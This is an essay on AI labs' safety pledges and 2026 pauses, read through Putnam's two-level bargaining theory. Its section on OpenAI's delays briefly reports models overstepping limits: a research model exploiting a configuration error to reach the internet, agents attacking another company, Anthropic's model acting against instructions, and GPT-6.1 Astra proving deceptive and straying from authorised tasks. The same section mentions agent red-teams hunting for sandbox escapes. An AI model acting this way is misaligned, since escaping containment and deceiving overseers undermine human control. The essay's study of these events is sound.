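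A company that breaks a modest pledge deserves less benefit of the doubt than one that breaks an ambitious pledge. Suppose B initially thinks A's chief is equally likely to be sincere or a cheat who will break any pledge. If a sincere chief promises five months, his backers will refuse half the time, so after a breach the chance that he was sincere is one in three. If he had promised only 3.5 months, a refusal would have been unlikely, and the same breach would lower the chance to one in nine.

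The US Senate records its votes, but a board can keep its discussions private, and an investor can refuse money in a phone call. Chief executives may also withdraw a pledge because they expect their backers to refuse. A leader who wants to escape a pledge can arrange a real refusal, for example by asking the board to extend a pause just after a bad quarter.

Three questions help to sort actual cases:

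- *Who objected?* An involuntary defection needs a ratifier who could have stopped the pledge and refused to accept it.
- *When did they object?* The objection, or good evidence that one was coming, has to precede the leader's retreat.
- *What did the leader do next?* A leader who wanted to keep the pledge will usually try to save part of it, as Sato's government did when it compensated the textile makers. A leader who wanted to break it has little reason to look for a compromise.

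Sato's failure to keep his textile promise counts as involuntary on all three criteria. Broken promises by AI companies are harder to classify because the companies' leaders have rarely named anyone who refused to support the promise.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

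OpenAI was then a charity without shareholders. It created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The promise became much more expensive to keep because investors had paid for a share of the profits that OpenAI would give up by keeping it.

A pledge can become impossible to ratify in this way without anyone changing their mind. If company A's staff were its only ratifiers and would accept a pause of up to 12 months, A could promise a nine-month pause. If A then took money from investors who would accept no more than five months, it could no longer keep that promise.

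OpenAI tried to get the new investors' consent in advance. In its investment documents, it put the charter's principles ahead of any duty to make a profit and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors who signed those terms had little ground for a formal objection. But the terms could not oblige anyone to invest again, and OpenAI kept needing more money.

OpenAI has kept competing, but that alone does not prove a breach, because the charter let OpenAI judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. It came nearest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023. Reuters reported that the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. The directors were trying to manage a crisis, and his refusal ended the idea before OpenAI's investors or staff had to accept it.

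No leader publicly tried to carry out the promise, so no ratifier had to refuse, and none of the three questions has a useful answer. The investors' arrival made the promise much harder to keep, but the charter does not prove that they made OpenAI break its word.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team led by Sutskever and Leike. The team was working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

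The promise was smaller than it sounded. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the team's portion of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. The announcement also left unclear how quickly the team would get its share.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that its allocation had never come close to 20 per cent. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

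According to these accounts, OpenAI's own managers refused before the team's leaders left. OpenAI did not announce a smaller guaranteed share or say that an investor had blocked the original one. Of the episodes in the company's early record, this one looks most like voluntary defection.

But people at OpenAI did not all want the same thing. Sutskever helped make the promise, and he and Leike presumably wanted the company to keep it. Other research groups and the teams running ChatGPT needed the same chips. If Altman wanted to deliver the full amount and those teams made it impossible, the defection was involuntary on his part. Nothing he did in public suggests that he fought for it, though a chief executive might well do that in private.

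The case also shows how a company can break a pledge without anyone deciding to break it. Managers can refuse one request after another, each time for a plausible reason, without ever voting on the 20 per cent pledge. A quarterly report of the chip-hours the team received would have exposed the shortfall within months.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they might be. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever it could not meet the precautions for the next level. Hubinger defended such policies that autumn as "pauses done right", because they stated in advance when a company would stop and what it had to do before restarting.

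The promise was always conditional. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to publicly acknowledge the change in risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise in the third version of its policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safety work. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development while it leads its competitors and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

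Kaplan told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. When Anthropic published the new policy, it added that tests often could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company probably could not achieve the highest levels of security without state help.

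Critics replied that competition had been just as foreseeable in 2023. They argued that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, so dropping it because of competitors removes the part that mattered. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, supported the emphasis on public reporting but worried that danger might now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

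A pause by Anthropic might have reduced the danger very little if every rival would have continued at full speed. But rivals, recruits and legislators had treated the promise to pause as evidence that Anthropic would behave differently under pressure. When the company replaced that promise before having to stop, they learned that it might also drop its next unconditional promise once keeping it became inconvenient.

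Judged by the three questions, the revision was mostly voluntary. Anthropic cited competitors and slow governments as its reasons, and neither is a ratifier. It was also not short of money, having closed a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier. The Pentagon was threatening the company that same week, but that dispute was over limits on the military use of Claude. Anthropic's leaders defended the new policy as an improvement, whereas Sato tried to rescue his promise.

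The best counterargument is that Anthropic's leaders may have expected its backers to refuse a pause. Pausing alone for long could have lost the company customers and future funding, and its leaders could see that without hearing it from an investor. Even then, the backers whose consent the policy formally required were not the ones pressing for a pause. Under the previous version, the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust, so the trust could object but had no vote of its own.

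Anthropic's staff were another possible check. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. People who joined for this reason should object if the practice ended, yet no mass resignation followed the February revision. The staff may have agreed with the reasons for the change, or they may have disliked it but not wanted to leave over it.

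### Delays at OpenAI in 2026

That summer OpenAI had to act on a safety promise of its own. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk until the company had worked out further safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

The first stop came immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped using its most advanced models in research whenever they could run code or reach the internet. The company restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately.

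On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a forthcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date.

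OpenAI continued some Astra training in environments that met the new security rules, while a significant number of other jobs waited for engineers to move them there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted on 19 August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but that neither was stopping. Anthropic said then that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) referred to recent training pauses at both companies, after Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also taken real-world actions against its instructions.

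OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

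In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

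Anthropic's delay at the end of November had no such trigger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

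The passage describes a postponed training run, which some news reports called a pause in releases. Postponing the run would normally delay the resulting model's release too, but Anthropic's existing models stayed available, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Amodei stressed that no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay. But Anthropic was under pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies.

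The five main delays were as follows:

| What the company delayed | Trigger | Length | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face incident and signs of critical cyber capabilities in Astra | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays" across its research, without a figure |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Open-ended as of 18 August | Part of the same cost |
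| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Less than a month, ending 1 October | Engineering work on new defences |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Permanent, with a successor in November | One planned release |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A decision to raise its safety standards | At least six weeks, from November to January | More than 100 technical staff moved to safety-related work |

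The new monitoring may end up costing OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. At that rate, a job that used to cost $5 million now costs about $6 million with monitoring. Backers can forget a two-week pause, but OpenAI will incur this expense on every monitored run, and somebody there will have to keep defending it.

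Anthropic reassigned staff from its capabilities teams, which will probably work more slowly while those staff are away. At the earlier estimate of about $12 billion a month, the six-week delay itself would cost shareholders about $17 billion. The shares rose on the news, so investors evidently did not expect such a loss.

### Whether short delays test the backers' consent

A delay tests consent only if at least one ratifier has both a reason and a chance to refuse. In most of the 2026 delays, no ratifier had both.

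All the delays with a known length were shorter than three months. In the example where the investors' limit is between three and seven months, the investors would accept any pause that short. Company A could carry out a six-week joint pause without anyone learning whether the limit was three months or seven. Only a pause longer than three months would narrow the range. If A promised five months and kept to it, B would know that the limit was at least five.

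An emergency also makes consent easier to get. After its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI faced lawsuits, new laws and further attacks if it continued unchanged. Investors who would normally refuse a pause might then prefer a two-week delay to no agreement. Their consent in August is therefore poor evidence of what they would accept when the danger is only predicted.

OpenAI's outside backers also had little opportunity to refuse the two-week pause. The company disclosed it afterward, when a hostile investor could complain but not prevent it. Customers did not wait long for the model either. Siddiqui reported on 11 September, five weeks after the warning about Astra, that OpenAI had already launched it. Demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power for existing ones.

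The August pause was a better test of OpenAI's managers. They had written a rule before knowing when it would apply, and they followed at least part of it when a valuable model triggered it. In the same announcement, they said they would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) presented this revision as part of a general tightening of standards. Adding precautions is very different from what Anthropic did in its February revision, but a company that can add precautions to its own rules can also remove them.

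Staff may have helped bring about the pauses. According to Fortune, some people in the industry saw them as a direct result of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Among them, the commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the letter. He implicitly acknowledged that the incidents came first, adding that next time the companies should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events". OpenAI's own account of its pause also begins with the incidents.

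Anthropic's six-week delay is more informative because no emergency forced it. Amodei called that length very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is also longer than the one month that company A's investors would accept if company B kept training. But Anthropic had already completed its share sale, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so the new shareholders had little chance to refuse the delay.

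A smaller measure in the same essay may show more about what Anthropic will accept alone. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei acknowledged this was much shorter than the 60 days he had called for. Anthropic accepts two weeks alone but asks for at least 60 days from everyone, much like company A, whose limit rises when its rival pauses too. The gap might equally reflect Amodei's view that a longer wait would achieve little unless others joined.

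The training delay may face a harder test in January. Amodei promised a delay of at least six weeks, so Anthropic can start the run on schedule without breaking that promise. If the security work is late, he will have to choose between starting anyway and asking researchers, suppliers and shareholders to wait again. By then rivals may have released new models, and the backers will have had more than a month to decide how much more delay they would tolerate.

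## Influencing the backers on the other side

A rival that wants Anthropic to delay training beyond January can try to influence the Anthropic staff and shareholders who would decide. Putnam thought much of an ambassador's work served this purpose, as when Japanese officials visited members of Congress or British diplomats lobbied Irish-American leaders. They hoped the people they met would then let the American government cooperate.

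### Side payments and linked issues

In the invented example, company B's chief executive wants a joint pause of seven months, but company A's investors will accept at most five and its cloud partner at most six. To get seven months, B would have to make the deal worth two points more to A's investors and one point more to the cloud partner.

B could pay some of this by renting machines that A would otherwise leave idle, but paying a competitor to hold back is legally risky. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug company can break antitrust law by paying a rival to delay a generic drug. A company that paid a rival to delay a model might face a similar claim.

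Linking the pause to another issue may be safer. B could offer to share its methods for stopping AI agents from escaping their test environments, which would save A's investors from paying to develop similar ones. As at Bonn, the offer would give them something that nobody on their own side could.

A linked issue can also narrow a win-set. In his November essay, Amodei described the third step of his plan as coordinating with China on safety while keeping American export controls in place. Keeping the controls may make talks acceptable to people in Washington who would otherwise oppose them. But it also rules out offering more chips, which is probably what Chinese developers would most like in return.

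Threats must be targeted as carefully as payments. Putnam advised governments to aim trade retaliation at undecided people, since committed free traders and protectionists would not change their votes. This requires knowing who is undecided, and he found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in one another's countries. Carter dealt with this by sending Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit and then explaining his political problems to Schmidt at length. Schmidt came to accept that Carter could not lift oil price controls immediately but could by 1981. A's chief executive could similarly bring a major investor to a meeting with B, so B would not waste its offer on the wrong group.

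### When outside pressure helps and when it backfires

*Reverberation* is a change in one side's internal opinion caused by pressure or messages from outside. According to Putnam, it happens because people who depend on foreigners do not want to offend them, and because people who are unsure what to think may learn from what outsiders believe.

The Bonn summit is his main example of pressure that helped. One German who was slow to support the stimulus said he was persuaded when even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, backed the idea. Dieter Hiss, who prepared the summit for the German government and favoured a stimulus himself, later wrote that summits can shift opinion just enough to turn a blocked minority into a bare majority.

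The central bankers were persuasive because people expected them to object. An investor who doubts the need for a pause will likewise learn more from a competitor who endorses one after keeping quiet than from a safety researcher who has always wanted one. Musk's September endorsement of pacing was therefore more useful than another safety researcher's would have been.

Pressure seems to have backfired in Italy in 1977, when the International Monetary Fund's first demands for austerity provoked strong opposition from unions and left-wing parties. The Fund's negotiator then met their leaders himself and rebuilt the proposal around long-term investment and recovery, while keeping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but that support collapsed when the party's moderates and hardliners quarrelled.

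The Italian example is ambiguous, though. The economist Luigi Spaventa argued that the unions and the Communists had wanted the austerity measures and found the Fund's demands useful in dealing with their own members. If he was right, some of their opposition was for show, like Schmidt's reluctance a year later.

Putnam suspected that pressure backfires less often than it helps, because governments avoid applying it in public when they expect a backlash. He thought a backlash was more likely when people saw the source as an adversary. Competing AI companies are adversaries of a sort, so B's engineers may suspect that A wants them to slow down only so that it can catch up. They have less reason to suspect this if A is ahead or has already slowed down.

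### What recruits tell the companies they turned down

Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, hoping to influence those companies' managers. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the broader strategy a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

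Suppose B offers jobs to 20 researchers, and five of them choose A because it admits outside evaluators. B's recruiters report this, and the managers with unfilled posts start asking why B has no evaluators. If each vacancy costs B $10 million a year, B would gain by admitting evaluators at any cost below $50 million a year, even if nobody at B cared about safety.

The same five refusals would not persuade B to pause training for several months, which could cost its shareholders billions. B could also offer higher salaries, or decide that the candidates were repeating what their new employer had asked them to say. Recruitment is therefore most likely to spread practices that are cheap and easy to see.

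Competition for researchers can also make a rival less cautious, as the departures of 2024 probably did at OpenAI. Suppose the most safety-minded researchers kept choosing to work at A, and the pause that B's staff considered ideal fell from five months to three. B's staff would then refuse any pause over six months, and the longest pause B could accept would drop from eight months to six.

Amodei names no candidate, rival or changed policy when he describes this practice, and he has an obvious interest in the claim. Some evidence suggests that rivals copy Anthropic. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. But the British government had asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so the rivals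 may have been responding to governments rather than to job candidates.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 gives better evidence of how one company's limits can affect its rivals' staff. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The Pentagon then wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

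On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which might force other military contractors to stop using Claude too. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The dispute raised the same problem as a pause would, because a company that kept to its limits could lose business to a rival that dropped them.

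Staff at the rival companies were already organising. In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees asked both companies to keep refusing the uses that Anthropic had refused. Their complaint that officials were playing the companies off against each other resembles the reasoning of A's investors, who accept a much longer pause if B pauses too.

An open letter from Google and OpenAI employees calling for limits on military AI had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The number soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini.

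Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it. In *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, Nolan (2026) reports that they signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness. By then nearly 900 people had signed the open letter.

Putnam called links of this kind "cross-table" alliances and admitted that his model largely left them out. The brief was a more serious step than a petition because its signatories took a competitor's side in court against the government. But OpenAI had told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label, so its employees who signed were not defying their managers. The open letter was a harder test of whether staff could change company policy, because its signatories wanted their employers to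 turn down business.

### Whether investors pressed for compromise

Investors pressed Anthropic to settle, apparently without threatening to withhold money. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that investors told the company's executives they supported it but wanted a solution. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, discussed possible solutions with other investors, and some investors approached contacts in the Trump administration. Some were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem".

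The contract was worth about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Investors worried much more about a ban on Claude at every company that worked for the Pentagon, because business customers supplied about 80 per cent of revenue.

Anthropic's investors disagreed about its standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six of them. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost money. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, noted that the largest investors, whose views mattered most, said little in public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the matter came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary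 Pete Hegseth. A trade group that included Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern but did not name Anthropic.

Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could no longer appear to give in without alienating employees and the customers his stance had attracted. Claude had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The Pentagon's threat had therefore made a breakdown more expensive for investors and a concession less acceptable to employees and customers. This is a clearer case of pressure backfiring than Italy in 1977.

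### How OpenAI and Google responded to their staff

OpenAI changed its contract three days after announcing it. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported that Altman had asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to rework the terms after a widespread backlash. Altman told employees on Monday 2 March that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday".

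The original contract restricted only the monitoring of Americans' private information. The new wording forbids intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI published it that day in an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Nobody had formally signed the new language when Axios reported it.

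Employees were probably one of several causes of the change. OpenAI's announcement did not credit them, but The Decoder attributed the change both to employees who publicly questioned the deal and to users who cancelled ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude. The revision did not change the weapons clause, which bars OpenAI's system from directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen that limit by changing its policy, unless the contract fixes today's rules in place, as OpenAI says it does. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got."

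The Pentagon had good reason to help Altman with his critics. It had just broken with Anthropic, and one of its officials had admitted that other companies' models were behind in specialised government uses. Putnam observed that negotiators often help each other in this way, since each wants the other's side to accept the deal. The Pentagon gave up little by agreeing to a few sentences about surveillance if, as it insisted, it had never planned to spy on Americans.

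Putnam also expected negotiators to build up each other's standing at home, but Amodei and Altman did the opposite. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and described some of Altman's statements as "straight up lies", while Altman suggested that companies should not abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. Such attacks could make it harder for either man to persuade his staff to trust a joint pledge, although both endorsed pacing six months later.

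More than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, wrote to Pichai in late April asking him to refuse classified military work, but they failed to persuade him. Google signed a deal for such work on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Decoder reported that Google gave the Pentagon access for "any lawful government purpose" and agreed to adjust its safety filters on request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own filters.

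The 2018 revolt over Project Maven had made Google wary of defence work in general (Nolan, 2026). By April 2026 a refusal would have achieved less, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply the military. Google's managers had also seen what happened to Anthropic. The February letter had relied on the companies refusing together, which was no longer possible.

Internal objections could still stop a narrower project. The Next Web noted that Google had left a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. Google's internal win-set was evidently different for selling general access to Gemini than for building a particular weapon.

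### How governments change consent inside a company

A government can offer a company's backers money, threaten to exclude the company, or promise to bind its competitors. The Pentagon's money had little effect on Anthropic because the contract was small. A government that wanted a company to pause would do better to offer its investors a side payment by funding safety testing on the company's idle machines.

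Exclusion is a stronger threat, but American courts disagree about when the government may use it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the supply-chain label was unlawful. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label imposed under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

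Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

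If the decision stands, investors at every AI company will have to consider whether a safety limit could lose their company government business. Officials who feared losing a race with China might also see a long pause as a sign of unreliability, though neither court considered that. Like the antitrust risk, this would shorten the longest pause that A's investors would accept and rule out the shortest pauses.

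A government could raise A's limit from one month to five without paying anybody if it promised to bind every competitor and A's investors believed the promise.

### Controlling owners and Chinese rivals

An appeal to staff works only if they can make someone with power reconsider. Musk controls SpaceX's board, so a letter from its AI researchers would matter only if he cared what they thought or could not replace them. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) confirms that his AI company had a classified agreement before Google did, but that doesn't show whether its staff objected.

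A rival would do better to persuade Musk himself than to campaign among SpaceX's employees. Amodei's September essay won Musk's public support within an hour, faster than any such campaign could have.

Chinese developers are harder to influence through their staff. Amodei's method depends on candidates who are choosing between two employers, and probably few people have offers from both Anthropic and a Chinese company. A researcher in China who publicly backed an American call to slow down might also look disloyal. Even if a Chinese company's managers agreed to slow down, the government could overrule them.

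Putnam expected pressure to backfire in this situation. Chinese officials who already see American talk of safety as a way to keep China behind could point to the export controls as proof. American companies may have more success sharing information than making demands. Amodei praised the White House for taking steps towards a hotline on which the two governments would report AI incidents to each other. With such a hotline, a Chinese official who wanted more caution could cite an actual accident without appearing to give in to the United States.

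## Where the comparison between companies and states fails

An AI company resembles a country for Putnam's purposes if its leader needs the consent of other people who can refuse it. There are good reasons to doubt this resemblance, and at some companies they are strong enough to rule it out.

### No vote to observe

AI companies don't publish who accepted a pledge, so an analyst can decide who the ratifiers were after seeing what happened. If OpenAI keeps a pause, the analyst can conclude that its investors consented, and if OpenAI breaks it, that they refused. Because this explanation fits either result, it can't be used to predict which one will occur.

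Putnam saw part of this problem. He wrote that any testable version of his theory needs a further theory of who holds power at home and what they want, and he thought that anything from Marxism to the study of bureaucracies might supply one. Roesch calls Putnam's account of ratification "underdeveloped" and treats governments as agents of domestic principals, who can change over time. But if analysts can change who counts as a principal, they can fit the theory to events even more easily.

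The remedy is to list the ratifiers before the outcome is known, because an analyst who waited could cite whichever evidence fitted the result. For each group, the analyst would record what it could withhold, how long the company would need to replace that, the longest pause the group would accept, and what would count as a refusal. Charters, cash balances and contracts help establish the first two, but preferences are harder to determine. The July staff letter might suggest that employees want a long pause, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

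Anthropic's postponed training run is a chance to try this. A list written before January would include the founders, the directors chosen by the trust, and the few researchers who can run pretraining. It would leave out the public shareholders, because they have little effective voting power and the company has plenty of cash. If shareholders' objections then led Anthropic to start the run before finishing its security work, the list would be wrong.

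One correct forecast would be weak evidence. A fairer test would cover ten or more pledges and compare forecasts based on the lists with forecasts from a rule that ignores backers, such as "a company breaks its pledge once a rival releases a better model". If the rule did equally well, the lists would be unnecessary for forecasting.

### Backers whom the chief executive chose

A chief executive hires the staff and decides whose money to take, whereas a president cannot choose the senators who vote on a treaty. Amodei recruits people who like Anthropic's safety practices, and Altman postponed a listing that would have brought in public shareholders. When such people approve a pledge, they may be expressing the opinion for which the chief executive selected them.

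Governments shape their backers' opinions too. After Congress refused to end the American Selling Price, the Trade Act of 1974 guaranteed future trade deals a yes-or-no vote. It also set up committees through which industries could talk to the negotiators. Putnam thought these committees in effect co-opted the interest groups, because their members saw directly what their demands implied. His theory therefore already covers leaders who cultivate consent.

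Selecting backers also takes time. Even a company that doubled its staff in a year, hiring only like-minded people, would need the whole year to make them half the workforce. Amodei published his first call for pacing in September and delayed a training run in November, so he had to rely mostly on existing staff.

Still, the objection largely holds. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff overruled the board in favour of the chief executive who had built the company. Google's staff did change their leaders' plans over Project Maven in 2018, but Sundar Pichai had inherited much of that workforce. If a chief executive's hand-picked staff approve a pledge he already favours, their approval is therefore weak evidence of independent consent, whereas their refusal would be strong evidence of independent judgment because he had chosen them to agree.

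### Founders and the single decision-maker

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky on the July letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." He was treating each company as a single actor, as many theories of international relations treat states. If that simpler model predicts as well as the two-level one, the internal level is unnecessary.

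Meta may be better modelled as a single actor. In the same week as the letter, Mark Zuckerberg told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values", although 62 Meta employees had signed the letter, including the chief scientist of Meta AI. Zuckerberg's opinion alone would have been a better guide to the company's position than the signatories' opinions. Musk has similar control over SpaceX. When the chief negotiator is also the only ratifier, the two-level and single-actor models give the same answer, so the simpler single-actor model is preferable.

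Research on diplomacy gives some reason to study bargaining inside the other companies. Putnam cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the international crises they studied. They concluded that understanding internal bargaining significantly improved predictions, especially about the least a government would accept. In the other half, the leaders agreed, so a model that treats each government as a single actor may have worked well enough.

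Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta does not let him keep researchers who want to leave. If departures forced him to reverse a decision he had publicly defended, the internal level would matter at Meta despite that control.

### Competition without an internal story

Perhaps companies break their pledges simply because their rivals keep going. In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios). Anthropic argued similarly in a 2026 report, summarized by Fudan University, that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so its choice can be explained without knowing what its investors or staff want.

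This explains Anthropic's February revision of its promise to pause fairly well, since the company cited competitors and no ratifier visibly refused. But the leading companies have behaved differently under similar competition. In August OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. Axios noted that both were preparing for expected share listings at the time. In November Anthropic postponed a training run while OpenAI released a new model. If the companies responded only to competition, neither would have delayed work alone.

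Competition is therefore an incomplete explanation, but these delays do not show that the two-level explanation is correct. OpenAI had just had a serious security incident, and a single decision-maker who saw more danger in the company's own models would also have paused. Amodei may have ordered the November delay simply because he thought it was right. The differences between companies support the two-level explanation only if they result from differences in the companies' backers, rather than in the dangers or the leaders' opinions.

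The two accounts also overlap. Because of competition, company A's investors would accept a five-month pause if company B paused too, but only a one-month pause alone. The dispute is over whether it matters that the investors, and not just the chief executive, respond to competition.

### The self-interest reading

Some critics think the September calls for pacing were mainly good for business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

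Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators holds even if Amodei is sincere. Bank supervisors have power because the government can impose large fines. Karpf sees entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at about $400,000, and an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If evaluators earned similar salaries, the money would have to come from Anthropic's funders. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light.

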